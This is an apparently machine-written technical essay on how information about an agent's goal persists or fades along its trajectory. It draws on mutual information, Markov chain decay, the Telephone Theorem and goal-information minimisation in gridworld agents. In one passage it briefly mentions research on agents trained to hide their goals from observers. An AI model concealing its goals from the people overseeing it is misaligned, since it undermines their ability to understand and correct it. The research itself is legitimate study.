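# Persistent goals and memory as slowly decaying information in agents' trajectories

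## What does it mean for information to last or fade along a trajectory?

An agent that pursues a goal shows signs of it both early and late in its behaviour. Signs of most other facts about its situation vanish within moments. Researchers who study persistent goals want to know how large this difference is, how to measure it, and whether it could help people recognise goals, or even agents, by observing behaviour. They draw on information theory, the mathematics of random processes and several competing accounts of agency.

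When a walker leaves a railway station for one of four villages, the choice of village affects the turn at the first crossroads and still affects the turn at a fork two hours later. The exact spot where the left foot lands on the tenth stride helps determine where the right foot lands on the eleventh, but after a few more strides nobody could work out that spot from where the walker is standing.

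Cases like this suggest a general proposal, which divides into three claims:

- The persistence claim: when a system behaves in a goal-directed way, information about its goal stays in its behaviour much longer than information about most other details.
- The inference claim: this persistence helps an observer to work out the goal, because evidence about it keeps arriving.
- The definitional claim: lasting dependence of this kind is what makes something an agent, so that measuring the dependence would be a test for agency.

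Any of these could fail even if the others hold. A goal might shape behaviour for hours while an observer who doesn't know about the four villages learns nothing. Persistence might also be a good clue to goals but a poor definition of agency, if many things that aren't agents have it too.

No single work appears to make all three claims. The proposal combines ideas from information theory, research on goal-dependent behaviour, and theoretical biology. The closest work to the definitional claim is *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026), which describes living organisation through constraints that act, decay and regenerate over distinct timescales. However, López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that persistence is not sufficient for agency, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats all display stable or recurrent behaviour, and a concept of agency that included them all would be of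 little use. On their account, agency also requires an internally generated anticipation of possible futures that changes how the organism deals with its surroundings. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly distinguishes the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises goal information, and proposes tests by intervention to tell them apart.

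### Measuring goal information

An agent's trajectory is the sequence of world states it passes through and actions it takes. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose its next action in a given situation. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so a walker at a crossroads turns left if the goal is one village and right if it is another.

The goal variable G is a random variable whose value specifies which goal the agent is pursuing. Van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, includes such a variable in a model of an agent with sensors, memory and actions. The variable is there to account for differences in behaviour that current sensations and memory do not readily explain. For example, hunger and thirst lead to different actions in the same kitchen.

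Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable before anyone has looked at anything else:

H(G) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

For four equally likely villages it comes to 2 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which a second variable reduces that uncertainty:

I(G;X) = H(G) − H(G|X)

Suppose the first crossroads separates two northern villages from two southern ones. The walker's turn there carries 1 bit of information about G, because it cuts four possible villages to two. Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It cannot exceed the entropy of either variable.

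Conditional mutual information, I(G;X|Z), is the information X adds about G for someone who already knows Z. If a later fork separates the two northern villages, the turn there adds a second bit for an observer who saw the first turn, while a bend that every northbound walker follows adds nothing.

Extra knowledge can also make a variable informative. Van Dijk gives the standard example of two independent fair coins and a third variable that records whether they differ. Neither coin carries any information about the other until one learns the third variable, and then each determines the other completely. Similarly, on the walk, "turned left" may tell an observer nothing about the goal if they don't know which way the walker was facing, but give them a full bit if they do. For this reason, researchers often measure the goal information in an action with the state already given, I(A;G|S), which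 is the quantity at issue in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026).

Goal information can also be measured over the whole walk. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) consider a person who holds one of N possible goals throughout a window of T steps. They define "goal revelation" as the mutual information between the goal and the sequence of states in that window, given the starting state. This is the average number of bits that an observer of the whole window would gain about the goal. Its maximum is log₂ N if the goals are equally likely, and it is zero if the policy ignores the goal. It does not depend on whether the person achieves the goal. For example, a walker who always ends up in the wrong village, but in a different wrong village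 for each intended one, reveals the goal perfectly.

Goal revelation depends on a prior, the probabilities the observer assigns to the candidate goals beforehand. If only one goal is possible, the entropy of G is zero and so is every measure of goal information, no matter how single-mindedly the agent pursues that goal.

A total over the whole window also doesn't show whether information about the goal persists along the trajectory. Suppose two walkers bound for the same village leave a station that has four exits, one for each of four villages. Both take the right exit, but one then wanders at random for two hours while the other heads for the village at every junction. Goal revelation is 2 bits for both, so telling them apart requires comparing parts of the trajectory.

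There are two ways to measure whether goal information lasts along a trajectory. An investigator who knows the possible goals can compute how much information early and late actions carry about the goal, given the state each time, and check whether the amount falls. An investigator who doesn't know them can compute the mutual information between the state at one moment and the state some number of steps (the lag) later. This second method measures everything that persists, including the walker's height and coat colour.

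### Why information fades

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present state. Whatever the past contributes to the future has to pass through the present, and this puts a limit on how much can get through. If X, Y and Z form a Markov chain in that order, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

By the data-processing inequality, the information that a trajectory's state carries about an earlier moment can hold steady or fall over time, but it cannot rise. For example, the state at two o'clock cannot carry more information about noon than the state at one o'clock did.

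The inequality applies to the complete state, which includes what the walker remembers and carries. The walker might stroll aimlessly for an hour, then pull out a written address and head north. An observer who sees only the road may think the information has returned, but it was in the walker's pocket the whole time.

The inequality gives the direction in which information changes along a trajectory, but not the rate. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2017) proves that in a finite Markov chain meeting two mild conditions, the mutual information between the states at two moments decays exponentially towards zero as the lag between them grows. The chain must be irreducible, meaning that every state can be reached from every other, and aperiodic, meaning that its returns to a state are not restricted to multiples of a fixed period longer than one step.

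The rate comes from the eigenvalues of the chain's transition matrix, the table of probabilities for moving between states. Such a chain eventually settles into a fixed long-run distribution over its states. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and corresponds to that distribution. Any departure from the distribution is a mixture of patterns, and each remaining eigenvalue is the factor by which one pattern shrinks at every step. The second largest eigenvalue in magnitude, λ₂, corresponds to the pattern that fades most slowly.

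Lin and Tegmark's derivation starts from a chain that has already settled. After a lag of τ steps, the probability of finding the chain in state b, given that it began in state a, equals the long-run probability of b plus a correction proportional to λ₂^τ. When they put this into a quantity that bounds the mutual information from above, the terms in λ₂^τ cancel, because the corrections for all the states b must sum to zero. The squared terms survive, which leaves

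C λ₂^(2τ)

where C settles to a constant at long lags. Lin and Tegmark treat the bound and the mutual information as equal in this limit. A fuller expansion makes the mutual information half the bound, which changes the constant and leaves the rate alone.

The result extends to hidden Markov models, in which an observer sees only the outputs of an unseen chain. This is closer to the walker's case, since observers see the walker's turns but not the intentions behind them. The outputs at two moments can never share more information than the hidden states that produced them, so the information shared by the outputs must fade at least as fast.

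The theorem describes long lags. At short lags the other eigenvalues also contribute, so the curve can have a different shape there. The theorem also assumes that the chain is irreducible and aperiodic. Without these conditions, the mutual information can level off above zero, as it does when an agent holds one of several goals and never changes it. No finite Markov chain can produce the slower decline known as a power law, which becomes relevant once goals have subgoals.

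### A variable with two states

The simplest example is a variable with two states that flips with probability p at each step. One such variable could record which side of the path the walker keeps to, with p = 0.1, and another could record which of two villages the walker is heading to, with p = 0.001. In the long run, each variable spends half its time in each state, so its entropy is 1 bit, and its present value can contain at most 1 bit of information about its past.

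For this chain λ₂ = 1 − 2p, which is 0.8 for the side of the path and 0.998 for the village. The probability that the variable has the same value after τ steps as at the start is (1 + λ₂^τ)/2. The mutual information between the two values is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin with that bias. After ten steps, the walker is on the original side of the path with probability 0.554, barely better than chance, and is still heading for the original village with probability 0.990.

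| Lag in steps | Bits remaining, p = 0.1 | Bits remaining, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.92 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.56 |
| 347 | practically 0 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.013 |

Once little information remains, each further step multiplies it by λ₂², which is 0.64 for the side of the path and about 0.996 for the village. The theorem applies to both, and both curves eventually decay exponentially toward zero. The village's curve decays more slowly because its eigenvalue is much closer to 1.

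### Steps and mixing times

Ten steps is a long time for the side of the path but a very short time for the village. We can put both on one scale using mixing time, which is roughly how long a process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state.

The exact definition uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The Cambridge lecture notes *Mixing times of Markov Chains* define the mixing time as the first step at which this distance from the long-run distribution is at most one quarter, whichever state the chain started in. In their opening example, card shuffling, it takes hundreds of moves to mix a pack of 52 by repeatedly moving a randomly chosen card to the top, but only around ten riffle shuffles. The threshold of one quarter is a convention, and the exact choice matters fairly little because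 after k mixing times the distance is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

For the two-state variable, the distance after τ steps is λ₂^τ/2, so the mixing time is the first step at which λ₂^τ has dropped to one half or less. The mixing time is 4 steps for the side of the path and 347 for the village. Ten steps are therefore 2.5 mixing times for the side of the path and about 0.03 for the village. After one mixing time each, the two variables retain 0.12 and 0.19 bits, so most of the contrast in the table has gone. The remaining difference comes from rounding up to whole steps. The side of the path, for example, reaches the threshold after 3.1 steps, which counts as 4.

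Measuring time in steps has another weakness, because the result depends on how often the observer makes an entry. Suppose an observer records the walker's intended village only once every hundred steps. The village then differs between consecutive entries with probability 0.09, almost the rate at which the side of the path flips from step to step, even though the walker's behavior hasn't changed. Over a lag of ten entries, the village would seem to be forgotten quickly on this record and retained almost perfectly on the original one, although the mixing time in minutes would be about the same on both.

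Every variable lasts about equally long when measured against its own mixing time, so the persistence claim needs a comparison with the mixing time of something else, presumably the rest of the agent's situation. The walker's destination village is persistent by this measure, since it still retains 0.19 bits after about 87 mixing times of the side of the path. The same destination can count as short-lived when compared with something slower, such as a lifelong dislike of hills. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) classes goals, beliefs and emotions as fast-changing variables of a mind, and reserves the slow class for general knowledge, preferences and personality traits, which change over months or years.

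## Why does most information die out while a little survives?

The walker's destination outlasts the side of the path because it changes less often from one step to the next. In *The Telephone Theorem*, John Wentworth argues more generally that, over long distances, information either passes from step to step almost perfectly or vanishes. The name refers to the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. One whisper may lose only part of the message, leaving the listener unsure whether a word was "dish" or "fish". By the end of a long line the wording has usually disappeared, but a player might still guess the message's length, because each whisper preserves length fairly well.

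### The Telephone Theorem

Let M₀ be the starting state of a trajectory and M₁, M₂ and so on the states that follow, forming a Markov chain. The argument has four steps:

1. By the data-processing inequality, I(M₀;Mₙ) cannot rise as n grows.
2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero.
3. A finite quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach some limit.
4. Close to that limit there is almost nothing left to lose, so each further step must pass on nearly all the information that remains.

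The limit may be zero, in which case the chain eventually loses all information about its initial state. Wentworth shows that if the limit is above zero, the surviving information is carried by what he calls deterministic constraints. These are quantities that one can calculate from each state and that keep the same value from one state to the next.

His main example is a sealed box of gas, with each Mₙ a snapshot of all its molecules. Collisions amplify tiny uncertainties so fast that a molecule's position soon gives no information about where it began. But the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same, so a much later snapshot still shows their starting values. The gas's temperature, density and pressure carry the same information.

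Leon Lang gives an exact account of a step that loses nothing in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. His lemma applies to variables with finitely many values. For a Markov chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂, these two statements are equivalent:

- I(M₀;M₁) = I(M₀;M₂).
- P(M₀|m₁) = P(M₀|m₂) for every pair of values m₁ and m₂ that can occur together.

A step loses no information about the start if and only if someone would always reach the same beliefs about the start from the state after the step as from the state before it.

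The proof rests on an identity that holds for any such chain:

I(M₀;M₁) = I(M₀;M₂) + I(M₀;M₁|M₂)

The last term is the step's loss. If it is zero, someone who knows m₂ learns nothing more about M₀ from m₁. The Markov property guarantees that someone who knows m₁ also learns nothing more about M₀ from m₂. Beliefs about M₀ are therefore the same whether they are based on m₁, m₂ or both. Conversely, if the beliefs based on m₁ always match those based on m₂, then m₁ adds nothing to m₂ and the last term is zero.

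Lang then uses the belief itself as the conserved quantity, defining fₙ(m) as P(M₀|Mₙ = m). At a lossless step, fₙ(Mₙ) equals fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and this quantity predicts M₀ as well as the entire state does. If the walker always remembers the chosen village correctly, anyone who could read that memory would be certain of the original choice before and after every step, however much the scenery changed. If the walker sometimes confuses the two northern villages at a particular fork, the beliefs before and after that fork no longer always match, and some information is permanently lost.

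### Surviving without an exact copy

Exact copying is rare, but Wentworth points out that information can also persist without it. Suppose someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. They repeat this with each new string, so the number of strings doubles every round. Each cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. No string exactly matches the one it was copied from, yet some information about the original length survives forever.

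The average length carries it. Round k produces 2ᵏ strings whose errors mostly cancel, so the average differs from the previous round's average by an error with a variance of only σ²/2ᵏ. Over all rounds, these variances add up to

σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = σ²

Even after infinitely many rounds, the strings are as informative as a single measurement of the original with error σ. If someone cuts only one new string per round, the variance after n rounds is nσ², which grows without limit. Suppose the possible original lengths follow a bell curve with standard deviation 10σ. The single line of copies then holds 3.3 bits about the original after one round, 0.5 bits after 100 and 0.007 bits after 10,000. The doubling population starts at 3.8 bits and never drops below 3.3.

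"Deterministic" therefore needs a careful reading. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, prove a version of the theorem in which the beliefs fₙ(Mₙ) converge in probability, meaning that the chance that they differ from a limiting value by more than any chosen margin goes to zero. Their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, adds that the chance of an exact match between successive steps can be zero at every step, as it is with the strings. Barron (2000), in *Limits of information, Markov chains, and projection*, had already derived limits of information and the convergence of Markov chains from the chain rule of information.

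This kind of survival requires more and more memory, with over a trillion strings by round 40. An agent with a fixed amount of memory cannot keep doubling its copies, so it needs some other protection against error.

### What the theorem leaves open

In a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, Lang calls its mathematics "pretty tautological". He summarizes the theorem in two points. First, predicting M₀ from Mₙ requires only the probabilities of M₀'s values given Mₙ, which is true almost by definition. Second, those probabilities eventually settle down, because a chain cannot keep losing information forever.

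This criticism is largely fair. The theorem offers no method for finding conserved quantities, and in the gas example they come from physics. But it does rule out the amount of information staying level while the beliefs it supports keep changing. A standard limit theorem in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) also helps identify the limit for a chain with finitely many possible starting states. The limit is the information about the start contained in facts that an observer could still establish however late they started watching, if they then watched forever.

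The theorem also doesn't show that only a little information survives. Wentworth has cited it as evidence that distant parts of a system interact through a low-dimensional summary, one with few components. The *Overview* rejects this because the theorem also holds for a chain that preserves everything. For example, a walker with a perfect diary would keep a record of every footstep as well as the destination. Noise and the limits of memory have to explain why most details fade.

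Lang also objects that the theorem keeps the thing to be predicted, M₀, fixed and moves the point we predict from further away. Wentworth wants to conclude that a summary of something nearby is enough to predict anything far away, which would require the distant target to vary. This objection is easy to answer for a single chain. If two starting states give the same probabilities for Mₙ, the Markov property guarantees that they give the same probabilities for every later state, so the distinctions between starting states that matter for the future can only become fewer. The objection still applies when there are many distant targets on different chains, since each may require its own summary. That is a serious problem for a general theory of abstraction, but less so for the study of trajectories, where there is only one chain of later states.

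For agents, the most damaging criticism is that we can learn little about finite times from a limit. Information about the walker's village and about the side of the path both falls to zero in the limit, although information about the village lasts far longer. Chan, Lang and Jenner suspect that the interesting summaries appear at finite stages, where the information temporarily levels off.

Part of the argument carries over to finite times. The total loss over all steps cannot exceed the initial information. With four equally likely villages, the initial information is 2 bits, so at most 200 steps can lose 0.01 bits or more each, however long the walk. But small losses add up. The two-village variable with p = 0.001 never loses more than about 0.011 bits in a step, yet after 1,000 steps it has almost no information left.

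Wentworth's later work, *Natural Latents*, replaces limits with explicit error bounds. In one example, Alice and Bob each flip the same coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, and each notes whether heads or tails came up more often. Seeing Bob's flips reduces the uncertainty about Alice's answer from 1 bit to 0.058 bits on average, even though neither record is a copy of the other. Bounds like this measure how redundant information is, but not how fast it decays.

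### Slow modes and metastable groups

Tzelios and Bishop (2021) study that rate directly in *Patterns that persist* because they want to understand how the first lifelike systems could have preserved traces of their history. Each of their models is a network of N states connected by one-way links. The system waits in a state for one unit of time on average, then follows one of the outgoing links, all equally likely. Because the average wait is the same in every state, information can't last just because some states change slowly, the way agate keeps its bands because its atoms stay in place. Every state can be reached from every other, so all information about the past eventually fades.

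They describe decay by rates instead of by factors per step. A mode with rate λ is multiplied by e^(−λ) in each unit of time, so a slow mode has a rate close to zero.

Most networks quickly lose information about their past. In networks of 12 states, the present state carries an average of 3.5 bits about the past at zero lag. At a lag of 15 time units, only about one network in 10²⁰ still retains 0.7 bits. In these rare networks, the states form groups, with frequent movement within each group and rare movement between groups. These groups are metastable, meaning the system stays in one for a long time but not forever. Fast modes describe how the system spreads over the states within a group, and slow modes describe how it moves between groups.

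Tzelios and Bishop searched for the 12-state network with the slowest decay and found one with two groups of six. Movement between the groups has a rate of 0.0011, while the next slowest mode has a rate of 0.65. To leave one of the groups, the system has to go through its six states in a fixed order, but at each stage other links lead back to earlier states, so it usually falls back many times before it gets out.

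If the two groups are about equally likely, the formula for a two-state variable gives the information that remains. After 10 time units, the system has lost nearly all information except which group it was in, which amounts to about 0.95 bits. About 0.7 bits remain after 100 time units and 0.08 after 1,000. In this finite-time counterpart of the Telephone Theorem, the group behaves almost like a conserved quantity over a long intermediate period, even though the information about it tends to zero. With M groups, a network can preserve roughly log₂ M bits in this way, so four groups could record a choice among four villages.

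A group's lifetime grows very quickly with its size. Under Tzelios and Bishop's approximate formula, a group of n states in the best network lasts about n! time units, which is 720 for six states. A group of 48 states that each last 10⁻⁴² seconds could survive for around the age of the universe.

Such lifetimes require a constant supply of energy, because the links that return the system to the interior of its group are one-way. At thermodynamic equilibrium, where movements in each direction balance, the longest possible lifetime grows only with the cube of the number of states. But using energy doesn't guarantee persistence, because the same kind of flow can also speed up forgetting. These results also depend on the equal waiting times, whereas a real system might last because some of its states are hard to leave.

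The random networks may exaggerate how rare persistence is. Tzelios and Bishop also tried 16-state systems made of four binary variables, at first allowing any transition. When they allowed only transitions that change one variable at a time, as physical changes tend to do, the fraction of systems whose slow mode had a rate below 0.003 rose from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻¹².

The restriction also affected where the information was stored. In the best unrestricted system, an observer following the four variables separately would have missed the group, but with the restriction, a single variable recorded it. When Tzelios and Bishop also required each variable to depend only on its neighbours, the system with the slowest decay still kept its information in one variable, and the rest of the dynamics corrected errors in it. This error correction emerged from a search that selected only for slow decay.

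Their one laboratory test gave a more modest result. They filmed microscopic magnetic particles as a rotating field drove them around a circular track, and estimated mutual information by comparing how much a program could compress the video with its frames in order and with them shuffled. Information about the particles' arrangement fell slowly at first, roughly with the square root of the lag. It then fell exponentially, at a rate comparable to the rate at which the field changed direction. The 70-minute recording gave no evidence of longer-lasting patterns.

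### Keeping a goal in unreliable memory

An agent that remembers its goal has a slow mode of this kind. While the walker heads for one village, their position, posture and passing thoughts vary across many states, all in the same group. The goal changes only when the system crosses into another group.

If the memory fails with probability p at each step, it survives n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). The average time to the first failure is 1/p steps, which is 1,000 steps at p = 0.001. For a goal to survive 10,000 steps with 99% probability, p would have to be about one in a million.

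Reliable goals do not require parts that are this reliable. Suppose an agent choosing between two villages stores several copies of its choice, each of which flips independently with probability 0.001 per step, and follows the majority. It could leave the copies alone, or it could repair them after every step by resetting any that disagree with the majority. The results after 1,000 steps are very different:

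| How the agent stores its goal | Chance that the majority is still right | Bits the majority retains |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.568 | 0.013 |
| Three copies, no repair | 0.601 | 0.029 |
| Three copies, repaired every step | 0.997 | 0.97 |
| Five copies, repaired every step | 0.99999 | 0.9998 |

Extra copies without repair help only a little, because each one still drifts towards chance at the same rate. With repair, the goal changes only if at least two of the three copies flip in the same step, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million. The goal's average lifetime rises from 1,000 steps to about 333,000 with three copies and about 100 million with five. For three copies, λ₂ rises from 0.998 to 0.999994 and the mixing time from 347 steps to about 115,600. Like the backward links in the 12-state network, the repairs return the system to its group before it can leave.

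These figures assume that the copies fail independently and that the repairs always work. If a single event can flip every copy at once, it limits the goal's average lifetime. When such an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening at each step, three repaired copies last about 250,000 steps on average and five last about 990,000, but adding more copies cannot raise the average above a million.

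Repair can also come from outside the agent's head. The walker could have a single unreliable memory but carry the address on paper and reread it every hundred steps. Just before each reading, the memory would be wrong about 9% of the time, but errors would not build up from one reading to the next. The goal would last as long as the paper does, provided the walker keeps checking it.

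## How much of a goal shows in behaviour at any one moment?

A reliable memory can keep a whole goal available at every step, but a single action usually depends on only a small part of it. The walker's action depended on 1 of the goal's 2 bits at the first crossroads and on neither at the bend that followed.

### One goal behind every action

*What do You Want to do Today?* (Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) models goal pursuit as a loop. At each step the agent observes the state of the world and chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Every choice also depends on a single goal variable G, so the policy π(a|s,g) gives the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. The goal stays the same until the agent achieves it or gives it up. It affects the world only through the agent's actions, so an observer can learn about it only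 from those actions or their consequences.

The model doesn't assume that the agent represents its goal explicitly. Van Dijk and colleagues start from the hypothesis that organisms use information sparingly because processing it takes energy. A resting blowfly's retina, for example, uses about a tenth of the fly's energy. An agent under this pressure should consult its goal as little as it can. In his thesis, van Dijk gives the agent a permanent store that holds the full goal and a working memory with limited capacity that holds whatever part the agent needs at the moment.

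### The least goal information an agent needs

Policies that perform equally well can reveal different amounts about the goal. Where north and east are equally good moves, an agent could go north for some goals and east for others, and its moves would then carry goal information that its performance doesn't require. To exclude this surplus, van Dijk and his colleagues look for the policy with the least goal information among those that perform well enough. They call the result the relevant goal information:

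min over π of I(G;A|S), subject to E[U] ≥ C

U is the utility of an action, the future reward the agent can expect after taking it, and C is the required average utility.

To solve the problem, they combine the two aims into one quantity, I(G;A|S) − βE[U], and minimise that. The number β sets how much performance matters compared with saving information. Setting the derivative to zero gives

π(a|s,g) = p(a|s) exp[βU(s,g,a)] / Z

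where p(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s across all its goals, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from a habit that ignores the goal, then shifts towards actions with a high utility for its present goal. If β is very large, only the best actions remain, and the agent divides its choices among equally good ones in proportion to the habit. (The thesis prints this formula with a minus sign in the exponent, which contradicts its own derivation and would favour the worst actions.)

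The formula isn't yet a solution, because the habit and the utilities both depend on the policy. The algorithm therefore starts with a uniform policy and repeats three steps:

1. Average the policy over the goals to get the habit.
2. Use the formula to compute a new policy.
3. Update the utilities to fit the policy.

It stops when the policy and the utilities have almost stopped changing. Van Dijk has no proof that this always happens, but reports good convergence in practice.

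Suppose the procedure is applied at one cell of an open room, where an agent has three equally likely goals, two due north and one to the north-east. For the north-eastern goal, north and east are equally good first moves, so the agent starts by choosing each with probability 1/2. Averaged over the three goals, it goes north with probability 5/6. In the next round, it uses that average as its probability of going north for the north-eastern goal. This probability rises to 17/18 in the round after that, and approaches 1 as the rounds continue. The information its move carries about the goal falls from 0.32 bits towards zero. The agent's routes are no longer than before, because going north starts a shortest route to each of the three goals.

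### One bit out of nine

The main experiment in the thesis uses a grid of cells divided into connected rooms. The agent can move north, east, south or west, and it loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, which is equally likely to be any free cell. Identifying the goal takes 9.4 bits, which corresponds to roughly 675 cells, but the agent can perform optimally using an average of 1.06 bits of goal information per step.

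Part of the explanation is that an action can't carry more information about the goal than the uncertainty about the action itself, which is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits when there are four possible moves. A grid with four times as many cells would add 2 bits to the goal but leave this limit unchanged. Four successive moves can carry at most 8 bits in total, so even an agent that tried to signal its goal through its moves would need at least five.

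The optimal agent uses only about half of the 2 bits because the best routes to different goals overlap. The 1.06 bits is the minimum for an agent that performs this well, so another agent could perform equally well and show more of its goal, while one that performed badly could show less. Knowing a distant goal is also often less useful for predicting the next step, an effect central to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*.

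Agents can do well with even less goal information. In their 2010 experiment, van Dijk and colleagues used a different grid with six rooms. The agent received a reward of 1 on reaching its goal, and each step of delay multiplied the value of that reward by 0.9. With half the goal information of the optimal policy, the agent achieved close to 90% of the maximum expected reward, about what it would get if it followed the optimal policy but arrived one step late on every trip.

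When an agent performs below the optimum, more precise information about its position can also make up for less information about its goal, and the reverse. Van Dijk finds that this trade-off disappears when the agent has to perform optimally. If an imperfect agent's actions contain little information about its goal, that may therefore be partly because it can easily sense its surroundings.

### Crossing points and habitual routes

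The average is 1.06 bits, but the amount varies widely between places. In both experiments, agents need more goal information in central cells than in outer ones. The 2010 paper's explanation is that goals lie in every direction from the centre, while most lie in the same direction from a remote cell. The thesis instead argues that an agent at the edge is usually there because it is heading for another cell near the edge, so it rarely needs to turn back towards the centre.

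The 2010 map also shows local peaks in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, especially where routes to different doorways cross. The doorways often have lower values than the cells around them. Only two moves are useful in a doorway, so a choice between them can carry at most 1 bit.

These peaks follow from the pressure to use as little goal information as possible. As long as one move suits every likely goal, the agent can make it without using the goal. It needs the goal only where different likely goals require different moves, which is often at a crossing point between two rooms. An observer learns an unusual amount from the move made there, because it can rule out every cell in the other room as the goal. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) reports similar behaviour in agents trained to hide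 their goals. Those agents followed a shared route until they had to turn.

An agent that uses less goal information also develops what van Dijk calls ritualised behaviour. It needs least goal information when it behaves as similarly as possible for different goals, so it tends to use the same paths whatever its destination. In the thesis, a map of where the agent spends its time shows a lattice of preferred cells in line with the doorways. A person who leaves home by the same street for work, the shops and the swimming pool does much the same. Nobody watching the person on that street could tell which destination they were heading for, although they may be thinking about it the whole time.

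### Which part of the goal matters

Two agents can hold the same number of bits about a goal and differ in whether those bits help them act. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, study this for agents that work with a compressed summary of the goal, Z. They call the summary action-sufficient if

I(A;G|S,Z) = 0

where A is the optimal action. Someone who knows the state and an action-sufficient summary can predict the optimal action as well as someone who knows the full goal.

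Their simplest example is an agent on a number line that can step left or right, with a goal equally likely to be one step to either side. A summary that records only the distance to the goal is enough to predict the agent's best possible score exactly. It is useless for choosing a step, because the distance is 1 in both cases and the correct moves are opposite. The missing direction is 1 bit, which is all the goal information needed to choose the step.

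Hyeon and colleagues found the same problem in simulated cube-manipulation tasks. They gave controllers perfect intermediate targets so that poor planning couldn't explain any failures. Controllers succeeded much less often with summaries trained to predict scores than with summaries trained to select actions, even though the scores rose reliably as the agent approached its goal. An investigator could therefore find plenty of goal information inside an agent and still miss the part that directs its next move.

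### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The phrase "goal information in behaviour" can refer to several different things:

- **One action, given the state, I(G;Aₜ|Sₜ).** This is the quantity whose average van Dijk and his colleagues minimise.
- **The whole trajectory so far, I(G;S₀,A₀,…,Sₜ,Aₜ).** This is everything that an observer who has watched from the start could have learned about the goal.
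- **The state at a given time, I(G;Sₜ).** This is what someone could learn about the goal from where the agent is, without seeing how it got there. It is useful when the actions themselves are invisible, as Strouse and colleagues point out for the forces that a robot applies to its joints.
- **Two moments of behaviour, I(Xₜ;Xₜ₊τ).** This is how much the behaviour X at one moment shares with the behaviour τ steps later. As with the walker's coat colour, what they share need not concern the goal.

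These quantities can behave differently, as in the example of a guard in a building with two courtyards. The guard's instructions are to check either every door on the north side or every door on the south side, with equal probability. The entrance corridor splits into north and south arms around the first courtyard. The arms rejoin in a middle corridor, which splits the same way around the second courtyard before the exit. The guard always remembers the instructions and takes the arm on the side they specify, so the goal carries 1 bit of information throughout.

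In this table of bits, the last column compares the guard's turn at the first junction with the guard's position and action at each step:

| Step | Place | Action, given position | Trajectory so far | Position alone | Shared with the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entrance corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | First junction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | First arm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Middle corridor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
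| 5 | Second junction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Second arm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Exit corridor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The information in the trajectory so far never falls. It would stay at 1 bit even if at step 3 the guard forgot the instructions, because the trajectory would still include the first turn.

Single actions carry information about the goal at the junctions but not between them. Each of the two turns carries 1 bit, but together they don't give an observer 2 bits, because there is only 1 bit to learn about the goal and the second turn repeats what the first revealed. For the same reason, nine steps at 1.06 bits each may not be enough to identify a 9.4-bit goal in van Dijk's grid. Measuring how much information is new at each step requires taking the earlier steps into account, which is how *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011) identifies possible subgoals.

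In the last column, the shared information falls to zero in the middle corridor and then returns, because the observer cannot see the guard's memory, just as they could not see the address in the walker's pocket. The measurement therefore depends heavily on the lag. Starting from the first turn, an investigator finds no shared information two steps ahead but the full bit three steps ahead.

Someone who sees a guard in the north arm already knows the guard's goal, so the next step forward adds no information about it and I(G;A|S) is zero there. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) calculates goal information differently. It measures how far the agent's policy departs from a default policy, which is the average of the agent's policies for all goals. Each goal is weighted by its overall probability, even in places that agents with that goal never reach. If a guard who somehow ended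 up in the wrong arm would turn back, the default guard in the north arm would go forward half the time and turn back half the time. The real guard always goes forward, which departs from the default by 1 bit.

The two calculations agree wherever the state carries no information about the goal, but elsewhere the default policy can give a larger figure. The conditional mutual information measures how much an observer learns about the goal from an action during normal behaviour. The default-policy figure depends on what the agent would do in the same place with a different goal, which may take an intervention to find out, such as putting a guard in the wrong arm.

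### Lasting goals that show only now and then

In the middle corridor, the guard's memory contains the entire goal, but the guard's behaviour shows none of it, because the goal affects behaviour only intermittently. Suppose a second guard forgets the instructions in the first arm and will toss a coin at the next junction. In the middle corridor, the two guards have the same position and take the same action, so an observer learns nothing about the instructions from either and can't tell which guard still remembers them. At the second junction, the first guard's turn carries 1 bit about the instructions and the second guard's turn carries none, so measuring zero bits there is good evidence that the goal has not survived.

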